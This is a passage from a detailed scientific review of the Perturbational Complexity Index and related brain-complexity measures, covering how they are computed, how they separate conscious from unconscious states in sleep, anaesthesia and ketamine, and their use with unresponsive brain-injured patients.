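The formula works only for large matrices. The third sequence in the table has six ones among its 16 digits, which gives an H of 0.95 and a normalised value of 1.57, well above the supposed maximum. For the sequence of zeros, H is 0 and the formula is undefined.

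If the pulse evokes almost no response, H is close to zero, and a few entries that crossed the threshold by chance could produce a high PCI because they would be scattered at random. Casali and colleagues found that PCI was reproducible as long as the pulse had triggered a significant response. A session without such a response gives no usable PCI value, rather than a low one.

### Why noise, local responses and uniform responses score low

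A matrix of pure noise would have a PCI of about 1, higher than any brain's, so PCI is useful only because researchers remove most of the noise before computing it. Averaging weakens activity that has no fixed timing relative to the pulse, and the threshold sets most of what is left to 0. This noise removal is the main technical difference between PCI and measures of variety in ordinary recordings, which can't separate the brain's own irregular activity from interference in this way.

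Averaging does not remove interference that the pulse itself causes, because this interference occurs at the same delay every time. The coil clicks loudly and can make muscles in the scalp and face twitch. Experimenters can play masking noise to cover the click. Ziemann and colleagues describe muscle artefacts as particularly difficult to remove, and Casali and colleagues discarded recordings with muscle contamination. Averaging can also remove part of the brain's response. If the cortex responds in a complex but different way to each pulse, the differences cancel along with the noise, and PCI will understate the complexity of the response.

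Three sessions with one volunteer show how the index varies across different responses. The researchers expressed stimulation strength as the electric field at the cortex, in volts per metre (V/m).

| State and stimulation | Response | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, 90 V/m | Many areas, active at different times | 0.51 |
| Non-REM sleep, 90 V/m | Brief, near the stimulated site | 0.21 |
| Non-REM sleep, 160 V/m | Many areas, steadily active together | 0.23 |

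The weak pulse during sleep left most rows of the matrix blank, and blank rows compress to almost nothing. Dividing by H, which is also small when there are few ones, corrects for the number of ones but not for their arrangement. The ones in a local response are bunched together in a few rows, so the matrix contains far fewer patterns than a random matrix with the same number of ones.

The strong pulse filled much of the matrix, but many sources switched on and stayed on together, so most of the matrix repeated the same few patterns, like the alternating sequence. PCI was high only for the waking response, in which distant areas reacted to the pulse, each with its own timing.

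### Values in healthy people

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 sessions with 52 people, 20 of them brain-injured patients and 32 healthy volunteers. The volunteers' values provided the scale for interpreting everyone else's. All 32 volunteers were tested awake, and 24 were also tested in non-REM sleep or under one of three anaesthetics.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
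| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, deep | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, intermediate | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Falling asleep (stage 1) | 1 | 0.39 | – |
| REM sleep | 1 | 0.46 | – |

Across 152 sessions, the lowest waking value was well above the highest value in deep sleep or deep anaesthesia. This is a stricter result than a difference between group averages, which many other brain measures also show. It matters because a doctor has to judge one person at a time, and if the ranges overlapped, a person's value would often not be enough to determine whether they were conscious.

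The waking values also varied little with the procedure. The researchers stimulated five areas, from the back of the brain to the front, with fields between 80 and 160 V/m. Neither the area nor the field strength had a significant effect on PCI, and it made no difference whether people had their eyes open or closed. Sleep and the three drugs act on the brain in different ways, but all lowered PCI to about the same level.

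For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after the pulse, complexity built up at a similar rate in every condition. It then levelled off in people who were asleep or anaesthetised but kept rising in people who were awake. The gap grew fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds. Casali and colleagues point out that this is about how long signals take to travel out from an area and back through reentrant connections, and about how long a conscious percept takes to form. The timing fits Tononi and Edelman's emphasis on reentry, although PCI does not show which connections carried the signals.

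The clean separation warrants caution. Casali and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating, and they took some of the recordings from earlier experiments. The sleep data came from Massimini's studies, including the one from 2005, and the midazolam data from Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues (2010), in *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*. The researchers knew from those experiments how waking and unconscious responses differed, and they designed PCI to capture the difference, so its success on the same recordings is unsurprising. The xenon and propofol recordings were new and are a fairer test, but they came from only 12 people.

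A small sample can also miss exceptions. If one unconscious person in ten had a high PCI, a sample of 24 would include no such people about 8% of the time.

Under moderate sedation with propofol, six people responded only when someone called their name loudly or prodded them, and all six had PCI values between the waking and unconscious ranges. Casali and colleagues conclude that PCI is sensitive to graded changes in the level of consciousness. That may be right, but 150 pulses take between 5 and 25 minutes at the usual interval of 2 to 10 seconds (Fogel, Zifman and Hallett, 2024, *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*). A drowsy person who drifted in and out of consciousness during that time could produce an intermediate average without ever having been in an intermediate state.

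### Ketamine and dreaming

In the 2013 anaesthesia experiments, the researchers counted people as unconscious when they no longer reacted to mild prodding or shaking. The results therefore could not show whether PCI tracks consciousness or only the ability to respond, and Casali and colleagues called for tests under ketamine and during dreams.

Simone Sarasso, Mélanie Boly and colleagues published such a test in 2015. They gave 18 healthy volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding, recorded their brains' responses to magnetic pulses, and asked them when they woke what they had experienced. Volunteers given propofol or xenon reported no experiences, while those given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room they were lying in.

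PCI divided the volunteers in the same way. It was low under propofol and xenon, but about as high under ketamine as in waking people. It was low under propofol because the pulse produced a weak, local response, and under xenon because the pulse produced a large wave that spread across the cortex in a uniform pattern. Weak and strong pulses had revealed the same two kinds of failure in sleep.

This is among the best evidence for PCI, because the index agreed with what the volunteers said afterwards even though all of them had been equally unresponsive. However, ketamine acts on different receptors from propofol, and it might keep the cortex's responses complex for reasons unrelated to the dreams. A report on waking also doesn't show when a dream occurred, so the dream could have come after the last pulse.

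Dreaming in natural sleep avoids the first problem because it involves no drug. In the one volunteer whom Casali and colleagues could record in every stage of sleep, PCI fell from its waking level to 0.39 at sleep onset, dropped into the unconscious range in non-REM sleep, and rose to 0.46, just inside the waking range, in REM sleep. The volunteer reported a dream when woken from REM sleep. This result agrees with the ketamine result and with other studies that Sarasso and colleagues reviewed in 2021, but one volunteer is weak evidence on its own.

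Among the volunteers, the highest value in an unconscious person was 0.31, and the lowest in someone fully awake was 0.44. Interpreting a value in between requires a cut-off. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) later set one, PCI\*, using data from 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious.

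### A faster variant

The original calculation is laborious, mostly because estimating cortical sources from scalp voltages requires many electrodes, a model of the head and a lot of processing after the session. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, publishes a notebook that goes through the calculation and compares a waking recording with a sleeping one, but users must have estimated the sources already. The reliance on sources also makes the index hard to apply to other recordings, such as those from electrodes implanted in the brain.

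In 2019 Renzo Comolatti and colleagues introduced a variant that omits both the sources and the Lempel–Ziv count. They named it PCI-ST, for "state transitions". It starts from the averaged voltages and proceeds as follows:

1. Reduce the recording to its principal components. These are weighted combinations of the electrodes, uncorrelated with one another, and a few of them usually account for nearly all of the response. Discard any component that is barely stronger after the pulse than before it.
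2. For each remaining component, compare its value at every moment with its value at every other moment. If the difference is smaller than a chosen threshold, treat the two moments as the same state.
3. Count how often the component moves from one state to another after the pulse, and subtract a slightly enlarged count from the period before the pulse. Choose the threshold that makes this difference largest.
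4. Add up the results for all the components.

PCI-ST is high when a response has many components and each of them keeps changing. It is low for a local response that dies out quickly, because there are few transitions. It is also low for a wave that moves the whole cortex together, because one or two components can describe the wave, even though it may be very large. The subtraction in the third step corrects for ongoing noise, as the statistical threshold does in the original PCI, since noise should produce about as many transitions before the pulse as after it.

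Comolatti and colleagues tested the variant on TMS-EEG recordings from 108 healthy people and 108 brain-injured patients. They found it as accurate as the original, and it took less than a second to compute. They also applied it to nine patients who received electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain for medical reasons. Complexity fell during sleep, as it did with magnetic pulses. Fogel and colleagues also say that the two indices perform similarly and that the variant is much faster to compute, although two of the three work for QuantalX Neuroscience, a company with an interest in the field.

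Although PCI and PCI-ST are equally accurate, their values are not interchangeable. PCI-ST is a sum of transitions and has no upper limit of 1, so a cut-off for one index cannot be applied to the other. Two people with the same PCI may also differ in PCI-ST, because PCI counts patterns in a matrix of zeros and ones, while PCI-ST tracks changes in voltage. Still, the agreement between the indices suggests that the difference between conscious and unconscious responses does not depend on the Lempel–Ziv procedure or on a particular model of the head.

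### What the index leaves out

Each PCI value describes the response to stimulation at one site. Casali and colleagues tried five areas in healthy people and found that the choice of site hardly mattered. After a brain injury it can matter a great deal, because a pulse aimed at severely damaged tissue may evoke no response even if the rest of the cortex works well. Researchers therefore stimulate several sites and, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, usually keep the highest value. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether any part of the cortex can still respond in a complex way. But the highest of several measurements tends to exceed a single one by chance, so the cut-off should be based on values selected in the same way.

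PCI also measures only cortical activity. The magnetic pulse acts mainly on areas near the surface, and the sources that researchers estimate from the EEG are all cortical. The thalamus takes part in the response, but the matrix does not include its activity or that of the cerebellum and basal ganglia. PCI therefore cannot test Tononi and Edelman's claim that the cerebellum and basal ganglia stay outside the dynamic core.

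Even within the cortex, the spatial resolution is coarse. Thousands of sources calculated from 60 electrodes can't vary independently, and neighbouring ones tend to switch on and off together whatever the neurons are doing. This blurring makes the matrix more repetitive than the underlying activity, which is probably one reason waking values are nearer to 0.5 than to 1. It also removes most of the differences between neighbouring groups of neurons, which neural complexity would count in a simulation.

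PCI combines integration and differentiation in one number. The volunteer who received pulses of two strengths in non-REM sleep had values of 0.21 and 0.23, although one response had barely spread and the other had spread almost everywhere. A researcher would have to look at the matrix to tell which response was which.

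## The index in patients who cannot respond

Doctors most need PCI for patients who cannot report anything, because a bedside examination depends on hearing, understanding and movement. Ziemann and colleagues note that brain injuries impair such abilities to varying degrees and in unpredictable combinations, so no single change to the examination would find every conscious patient.

Clinicians can instead look for a response in the brain rather than a movement. Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a patient diagnosed with UWS while she was told to imagine performing certain tasks, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers following the same instructions. Neurologists now say that patients who respond to commands in this way but not with their bodies have "cognitive motor dissociation". *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* describes a search for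 such responses in 353 adults at six centres, using brain scans and EEG. These tests require hearing, language and sustained attention, which PCI does not, because the magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex directly and the patient has no task to perform.

### Setting the cut-off

Casali and colleagues' 2013 study included six patients in UWS, with PCI values between 0.19 and 0.31, and six in MCS, with values between 0.32 and 0.49. The two ranges almost touched, and twelve patients were too few to establish a boundary. The diagnoses were also an unreliable basis for one, since some of the UWS patients might have been conscious.

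Silvia Casarotto and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They set the cut-off using only people who could report their experiences, then applied it to patients who could not. Their benchmark group was 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. The unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon.

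To choose the cut-off, the researchers compared sensitivity (the share of conscious people above it) and specificity (the share of unconscious people at or below it) at each possible value. A cut-off of 0.31, which they called PCI\*, gave 100% for both. For both the benchmark group and the patients, they used each person's highest PCI across the stimulated sites. Including brain-injured people made the benchmark more useful because their results showed that an injury does not by itself push a conscious person's PCI below the cut-off.

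The 100% figure comes from the same people whose values determined the cut-off, so it probably overstates how well PCI\* would work in a new group. The margin is also narrow. The highest value under midazolam in 2013 was 0.31, while *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) reports values as low as 0.32 in healthy, awake people.

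A larger difficulty is that the benchmark cannot show how often an injured, unconscious brain produces a high PCI. Everyone in the unconscious part of the benchmark was asleep or anaesthetised. It included nobody who was unconscious because of a brain injury, since such people cannot later confirm that they experienced nothing.

### Results in two groups of patients

Casarotto's team applied PCI\* to 81 patients. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with 24 new patients and the same cut-off, and reported the results in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020).

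| Result | Casarotto's team, 2016 | Sinitsyn and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MCS patients | 38 | 12 |
| – above PCI\* | 36 (94.7%) | 11 (92%) |
| UWS patients | 43 | 11 |
| – above PCI\* | 9 (21%) | 4 (36%) |
| – at or below PCI\*, with a response | 21 (49%) | 7 (64%) |
| – no significant response | 13 (30%) | 0 |

The remaining patient in Moscow had recently emerged from MCS and had a PCI of 0.52. A PCI of 0 in these studies means that no stimulated site produced a significant response, not that the response was very simple. In the 2016 study, most of the UWS patients with a PCI of 0 had injuries caused by lack of oxygen. The Moscow group included only four UWS patients with such injuries, which may explain why no one in it had a PCI of 0.

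The two sensitivities are close, but the second, based on 11 successes in 12 patients, is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to almost 100%, compared with about 82% to 99% for the larger group.

In the Moscow study, neurologists examined each patient five times over two or three days and used the best of the five diagnoses. The patients had taken no drugs that affect the nervous system for at least a week, and the two researchers who analysed the responses did not know the diagnoses. However, one of those two was Casarotto, and the team used the same equipment and procedure as in 2016. The study therefore shows that the result holds for different patients in a different hospital, but not that researchers unconnected to the original team would obtain it.

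The team also stimulated fewer sites, because of the patients' injuries and because many became tired during the session. Half the patients received pulses at only one site, whereas about 71% of the patients in 2016 had received them at three or more. Since researchers keep only each patient's highest value, testing fewer sites could have made some patients' PCI too low.

The PCI values of the UWS patients in Moscow formed two well-separated groups. The seven low values ranged from 0.20 to 0.26 and the four high ones from 0.45 to 0.56, so a somewhat different cut-off would have divided the patients in the same way. The two groups had almost the same average score on the behavioural scale, about 6 out of 23, so an examiner could not have told them apart by their behaviour.

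PCI did not reflect how much a patient could do, either. Neurologists divide MCS into "plus", for patients who show some use of language, such as following a command, and "minus", for those who do not. PCI did not differ significantly between the two groups in either study, and the highest value in the Moscow study, 0.61, came from an MCS-minus patient. The evidence therefore supports using PCI to look for consciousness in patients, but not to rank them by how conscious they are.

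### Why an awake patient can respond like a sleeper

UWS patients with low values are awake with their eyes open during the test, yet a pulse produces the kind of simple response seen in deep sleep. To find out why, Rosanova and colleagues compared 16 of these patients with 20 healthy people who were awake, eight of whom they also recorded in non-REM sleep.

In non-REM sleep, cortical neurons respond to an input with a brief burst of activity, then fall silent together for a few hundred milliseconds, called an OFF-period. During sleep, the brainstem releases less of the chemicals that keep the cortex active. Potassium currents that build up as neurons fire can then silence them, and inhibition from other neurons may contribute. A silent region cannot pass a signal on, so the chain of responses ends there.

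Electrodes on the scalp cannot record individual neurons, but an OFF-period appears in the EEG as a large slow wave and a drop in activity above 20 cycles per second. Rosanova and colleagues found both in all 16 patients, at every site they stimulated. The drop appeared whether or not slow waves were present before the pulse. This suggests that a pulse can reveal a tendency of neurons to fall silent that an ordinary EEG recording might not show.

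They also measured how long the pulse continued to influence the stimulated area. While its influence lasts, the EEG waves there line up in the same way after every repetition, and afterwards their timing varies.

| Measure | Healthy, awake | Healthy, non-REM sleep | UWS with low PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drop in fast activity | No drop | 127 ms | 103 ms |
| End of the pulse's local influence | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
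| Time when PCI stops growing | 272 ms | – | 197 ms |

*Average times after the pulse. The second row is for stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head.*

Among the patients, PCI tended to stop growing earlier when the silence came earlier, and the timing of the silence accounted for 46% of the variation in when PCI stopped growing. The researchers also followed one patient from UWS through MCS to recovery of consciousness. As the patient improved, the drop in fast activity became weaker, the pulse's influence lasted longer, and PCI rose to the level of healthy, awake people.

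This is good evidence that OFF-periods explain low PCI in these patients, though it is a correlation. Sinitsyn and colleagues found a similar loss of fast activity in their own low-PCI patients. *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* supports the proposed cause with a simulated network, in which neurons that become less excitable after firing disrupt the build-up of complex responses. The evidence that OFF-periods explain the loss of consciousness is weaker, because Rosanova and colleagues chose only patients with low PCI. Cortical silence after a burst of activity also occurs in awake people with focal brain injuries. It may impair a particular function in them without ending consciousness, so its effect on consciousness probably depends on how widely it spreads.

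The mechanism matters for treatment because OFF-periods may be reversible. A patient whose cortex is largely intact but keeps falling silent might improve if doctors could restore its normal excitability, but such a treatment could not replace cortex destroyed by injury.

### Interpreting a high value

A UWS patient with a PCI above 0.31 may be conscious but unable to show it. The patient may instead be unconscious during the test but have a cortex capable of supporting consciousness. Or the high value may be a false positive, with neither consciousness nor the capacity for it. The two patient studies refer to a possible "capacity for consciousness", which covers the first two possibilities, although these are very different for the patient and the family.

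Sinitsyn and colleagues argue that the simplest assumption is that these patients have a capacity for consciousness, because high values have always accompanied consciousness where researchers could check. The argument has some force, because if all 43 UWS patients in the 2016 study were unconscious, PCI had a false-positive rate of 21% among them, compared with zero in the benchmark. But it depends on injured brains following the same rule as sleeping and anaesthetised ones. A surviving area of cortex might respond in a complex way even if the brain as a whole no longer supports experience. Muscle activity or the sound of the coil could also contaminate the recording and raise the value.

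Researchers count a high value in an MCS patient as a correct detection and a high value in a UWS patient as possible hidden consciousness, so no UWS patient can count as a false positive. If they treated every UWS diagnosis as correct, specificity would be 79% in the 2016 study and 64% in Moscow. Those figures are probably too low, because bedside diagnoses are often wrong. But setting aside a diagnosis only when the PCI value conflicts with it would be circular. The patient studies can therefore estimate PCI's sensitivity in MCS but cannot establish its specificity in UWS.

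### Evidence from recovery and other tests

Later recovery is one source of outside evidence. In the 2016 study, six of the eight high-PCI UWS patients with a known outcome later progressed to MCS. In Moscow, one of three did so within six months. The difference between these proportions could easily be due to chance, and in total seven of the eleven patients progressed.

To show that PCI predicts recovery, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar ones who had low values. The Moscow study could not make this comparison because the outcomes of all seven of its low-PCI patients in UWS were unknown. Researchers also cannot tell from a patient's recovery whether the patient was already conscious or only had a cortex capable of consciousness, since patients of both kinds might improve.

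A lack of recovery is just as ambiguous. One Moscow patient in UWS had a PCI of 0.56, higher than 11 of the 12 MCS patients, but was still in UWS six months later. Her high value may have been a false positive, or she may equally have been conscious throughout, with permanent damage that prevented her from understanding speech or moving on purpose.

More recent work on outcomes mostly uses PCI-ST, the faster variant. In a review, Ziemann and colleagues report that it accurately predicted recovery of consciousness, especially when calculated from EEG activity between 9 and 12 Hz. Researchers would need to confirm this band in new patients, because the band that performs best in one sample may do so partly by chance. Ziemann and colleagues also cite evidence that measures based on TMS-EEG can detect recovery before it is visible in behaviour. That would support the idea that PCI reflects something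 not visible in behaviour, but it would not show when experience returned.

Researchers can also follow PCI and behaviour together in treatment studies. According to the same review, patients who responded to repetitive magnetic stimulation had higher PCI-ST values before treatment than those who did not. In MCS patients given electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, PCI-ST rose as their behaviour improved. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability*, gave ten MCS patients ten days of real magnetic stimulation and, after a two-week break, ten days of sham stimulation. Behavioural scores improved more with the real treatment. If researchers measured PCI often during such a trial, they could see whether it changed before or after behaviour.

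PCI can also be compared with brain metabolism, which can be measured without a magnetic pulse. Bodart, Gosseries and colleagues (2017), in *Measures of metabolism and complexity in the brain of patients*, examined both in people with disorders of consciousness, and Ziemann and colleagues report that PCI is related to the metabolism that remains after an injury. This relation makes it less likely that high PCI values are merely recording errors, but it is only indirect evidence of consciousness, because severe damage can reduce both metabolism and complexity whether or not the patient has experiences.

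Ordinary EEG also gives some support. In Moscow, a specialist who did not know the diagnoses graded each patient's resting EEG by eye. Six patients had only mildly abnormal recordings: four in MCS, the patient who had emerged from it, and one in UWS. The UWS patient had a high PCI and was the one who later progressed to MCS. A mildly abnormal EEG is thus a reason to doubt a diagnosis of UWS even without PCI, and it is easy to obtain.

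A more abnormal EEG is less informative. Two of the Moscow MCS patients had severely abnormal recordings but PCI values of 0.53 and 0.61. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues also found high PCI in MCS patients whose EEG showed mostly slow delta waves and very little of the alpha rhythm typical of healthy wakefulness. PCI is therefore most likely to add information when the resting EEG is abnormal.

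The most convincing evidence that a high PCI indicates consciousness would be a response to commands in the same patient. A patient who imagines moving when asked to, and stops when asked to, must have heard and understood the instructions. Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest trying such tests on high-PCI UWS patients, along with interfaces that translate brain activity into signals. A conscious patient may have lost the use of language, so a failure would not prove that PCI was wrong. But if high-PCI patients passed no more often than low-PCI patients with similar injuries, hidden consciousness would become a less plausible explanation for the high values.

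Patients who recover might also describe what they remember from the time of the test, the same kind of delayed report that researchers use for dreams and ketamine. A memory of the test itself would be strong evidence that the patient was conscious at the time, but a lack of memories after a severe brain injury would prove little.

### What a low value can exclude

A low PCI does not rule out consciousness. Across the two studies, PCI missed three of 50 MCS patients, all of them MCS-minus. The missed patient in Moscow had a PCI of 0.27 at the only site the team stimulated, so stimulating another site might have given a higher value.

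Bai, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, describe another possible miss. Their patient, a 47-year-old woman, was in MCS-minus nine months after a brain haemorrhage, but her PCI was 0.28. It was 0.30 after one session of repetitive magnetic stimulation and 0.37 after 20 sessions, by which time she could follow simple commands. She may have been conscious from the start despite her low PCI, but the initial diagnosis depended on how she moved in response to pain, and purposeful movements are hard to tell from reflexes. The study had no comparison patient, so it cannot show that the treatment caused her improvement.

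Some low PCI values have practical causes, such as a pulse that is too weak or reaches damaged tissue. Drowsiness also lowers PCI, so researchers must keep patients awake, if necessary by rousing them with touch and pressure, as examiners do. Because the index is based on an average over several minutes, a patient whose awareness comes and goes might have a low PCI on one day and a high one on another.

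Reduced complexity can accompany confusion as well as unconsciousness, which is a further reason for caution. Delirium is a sudden, fluctuating disturbance of attention, thought and level of consciousness, but a delirious person is not necessarily unconscious. In a review, Ziemann and colleagues describe a study of 33 people soon after a stroke, in which PCI-ST was lower in the 14 who developed delirium. A randomly chosen patient without delirium would have had a higher value than a randomly chosen patient with it about 94% of the time. The review reports similar results in a second, unpublished group of 34 patients. These values do not show how many delirious patients would fall below PCI\*, because the two versions of the index use different scales.

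The reliability of a PCI result in UWS patients depends heavily on error rates that are unknown. Suppose that 20 of 100 UWS patients are conscious, and that PCI is above the cut-off in 94% of conscious patients and 10% of unconscious ones. About 19 conscious and 8 unconscious patients would have high values, so roughly 30% of the patients with high values would be unconscious. Only one of the 73 patients with low values would be conscious. But the 94% figure comes from MCS patients, who can still show some signs of awareness. If PCI detected only half of the conscious UWS patients, 10 of the 82 patients with low values would be conscious, or about one in eight.

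A low value should therefore lower a doctor's estimate of how likely a patient is to be conscious, and lower it further if stimulating several sites gives low values and the patient stayed awake. But it is not a safe basis for treating the patient as incapable of experience. A PCI of 0 needs particular care, because there may be no measurable response only because of where or how strongly the researchers stimulated the brain.

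### Guidelines and practical use

Official support for PCI is limited. The American Academy of Neurology's 2018 review concluded that no diagnostic procedure for these patients had moderate or strong evidence, and said only that PCI could possibly help to distinguish MCS from UWS. Sarasso and colleagues, who include several developers of the index, wrote in 2021 that international guidelines had "formally recommended" complexity measures. This may be true of their use as additional tests, but it could suggest stronger evidence than the American review found.

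The American review appeared before the Moscow study, which Sinitsyn and colleagues designed partly to meet the standards of such reviews. They used an accepted behavioural diagnosis, kept it from the researchers who analysed the recordings, and published each patient's results. Their success strengthens the case that PCI is sensitive, but there is still no independent way to tell whether a patient with UWS is conscious.

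In a 2026 review, Ziemann and colleagues describe TMS-EEG as an objective tool for inferring hidden consciousness and suggest that about 20% of UWS patients may have it. That estimate is essentially the share of UWS patients above PCI\* in 2016, so it relies on those high values correctly indicating consciousness. The review's many contributors include several developers of PCI. They recommend interpreting TMS-EEG results together with brain scans and other tests.

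Few hospitals can currently use the original method. It requires a magnetic stimulator, an EEG system with at least 60 electrodes that can tolerate the pulses, a brain scan to guide the coil, and staff trained to remove interference. Recording sessions in the Moscow study took up to three hours, including time to attach the electrodes. Patients in that study also spent a week without drugs that affect the nervous system, which may be unsafe for a patient who needs them to prevent seizures.

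PCI-ST can work with fewer electrodes. In a comparison that Ziemann and colleagues cite, its sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below that of the original index. It still needs an effective pulse and a clean recording. In the first 50 milliseconds, the response should reach about 10 microvolts from peak to trough, and operators can now check this on a screen while they adjust the coil. According to the review, it is uncertain whether smaller sets of electrodes allow researchers to remove interference as well as 60 do.

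## Complexity of spontaneous brain activity

A measure that needed no magnetic pulse would be much easier to use than PCI. Most hospitals can record an ordinary EEG, and researchers could also reanalyse recordings from past experiments. Many groups have therefore looked for signs of consciousness in spontaneous activity, the brain's activity when no one is stimulating it. One common approach is to measure signal diversity, the variety of patterns in a recording.

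### From a recording to a score

Researchers can also apply Lempel–Ziv complexity, the pattern count used in PCI, to a recording of spontaneous brain activity. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin* (Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2017) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The researchers estimated the activity at 90 points in the brain and cut the recordings into two-second segments of 1,200 time steps. At each time step, they gave a point a 1 if the amplitude of its signal was above that signal's average, and a 0 otherwise. They then wrote out the digits for ten randomly chosen points, one time step after another, and counted the distinct patterns. They also calculated a single-channel version, which treats each point separately and so measures only variety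 over time.

To put the count on a scale from 0 to 1, they divided it by the count for the same digits in random order. But this does not correct for the speed of brain waves. A slow wave stays above or below its average for many time steps in a row, which produces long runs of identical digits and a low count. Deep sleep and most anaesthetics slow the EEG, so a fall in complexity might reflect only this slowing, which is already visible in the waves.

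Phase randomisation can test whether slower waves alone explain a fall in complexity under anaesthesia. It breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount in time, and recombines them. This keeps the original mixture of fast and slow waves but removes any other structure. Suppose a waking recording contains 400 patterns and an anaesthetised one 300. If their phase-randomised versions contain 500 and 375, both recordings reach 80% of the randomised count, and slower waves explain the whole fall. If the randomised versions contain 500 and 450, the ratios are 80% and 67%, so slower waves explain only part of it.

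Two related measures use entropy instead of a pattern count. Amplitude coalition entropy is high when the set of active points keeps changing, and synchrony coalition entropy is high when the set of points whose waves are in step keeps changing.

### Anaesthesia and sleep

In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) found that signal diversity fell on all three measures in people given propofol. The fall was still clear when they used only ten EEG channels. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* reports that Lempel–Ziv complexity fell in rats under propofol, even after a correction for slower waves.

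*Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* reports that neural complexity (C_N), the 1994 measure, also falls from its waking level, by about 91% under propofol but only about 35% under a surgical dose of ketamine. The difference between the drugs fits Tononi and Edelman's prediction, but the 35% fall fits less well, since people under ketamine often dream.

Studies of sleep show a similar pattern. According to *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, many studies using different measures have found that EEG complexity is higher in waking and REM sleep than in non-REM sleep, and that it falls further as non-REM sleep deepens. Results for REM sleep vary, with complexity close to the waking level in some studies and between the levels of the two lightest stages of non-REM sleep in others.

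The result also depends on where the electrodes are. Olejarczyk, Gotman and Frauscher (2022), in *Region-specific complexity of the intracranial EEG in the sleeping human brain*, calculated fractal dimension, a measure of how jagged a signal is, for recordings from 1,772 places inside people's brains. Fractal dimension generally rose with wakefulness, but in regions towards the back and side of the brain it did not differ between waking and the second stage of non-REM sleep. In one part of the temporal lobe, it did not differ between any two stages.

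Muscle activity could confound all these comparisons. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* warns that muscles and eye movements tend to contaminate EEG signals. Muscles produce fast, irregular electrical activity and relax in sleep and under anaesthesia, so they could make a waking recording look more diverse for reasons unrelated to the brain. Schartner's group removed frequencies above 30 cycles per second from the MEG recordings partly for this reason.

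### Psychedelic drugs

The 2017 MEG study was the first to find signal diversity above the level of normal wakefulness. The researchers reanalysed three experiments in which people received a placebo and one of three drugs: psilocybin, LSD or a dose of ketamine too low to cause anaesthesia. All the participants were awake with their eyes open.

| Result | Psilocybin | Ketamine | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
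| Participants | 14 | 19 | 15 |
| Share with a higher value on the drug | 86% | 100% | 93% |
| p-value for the group | 0.17 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Share with a large increase, before correction | 57% | 74% | 93% |
| Share with a large increase, after correction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Single-channel Lempel–Ziv complexity. The first two results include the correction by phase randomisation. An increase counts as large if it is more than 0.7 times the typical variation between segments.*

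The increase was consistent for ketamine and LSD but not statistically significant for psilocybin. The last two rows show that much of the increase came from a change in the mixture of brain waves. All three drugs weakened the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of roughly ten cycles per second, and a signal is more varied when its regular rhythm is weaker. Some increase remained after correcting for this change, but it was no longer large in any individual.

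Schartner and colleagues also compared the increase in diversity with what people said about their experiences. Those with a larger increase on psilocybin or ketamine tended to report a more intense experience overall. On LSD, the increase was strongly related only to a rating that people gave in the scanner, perhaps because the later questionnaire asked about the drug's peak, which had passed before the scan. No single question, such as how vivid a person's imagination was, was consistently related to diversity across the three drugs. These results are tentative because the samples were small and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

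### A review of 182 studies

Sarasso and colleagues searched for human studies that had used complexity measures to compare states of consciousness and found 182, the earliest from 2005. Of these, 159 were observational, meaning they analysed brain activity without stimulating the cortex, and the other 23 stimulated it.

The review also divides the studies by how they estimated the brain's repertoire of states. In 102 studies, researchers used recordings to build a network of brain regions, then measured how far the network combined separate modules with links between them. In 86, they measured the variety of activity over time, as Lempel–Ziv complexity does. In 23, they combined the two approaches, for example by tracking how the network changed from moment to moment. These counts total more than 182, so some studies must belong to more than one group.

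According to the review, every study that compared conscious with unconscious people found higher complexity in the conscious ones. This agreement across so many methods would be hard to explain if complexity had nothing to do with consciousness. But it is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the review's authors helped to develop PCI, and researchers may be less likely to publish a complexity measure that fails. The review did not estimate how often such failures go unpublished.

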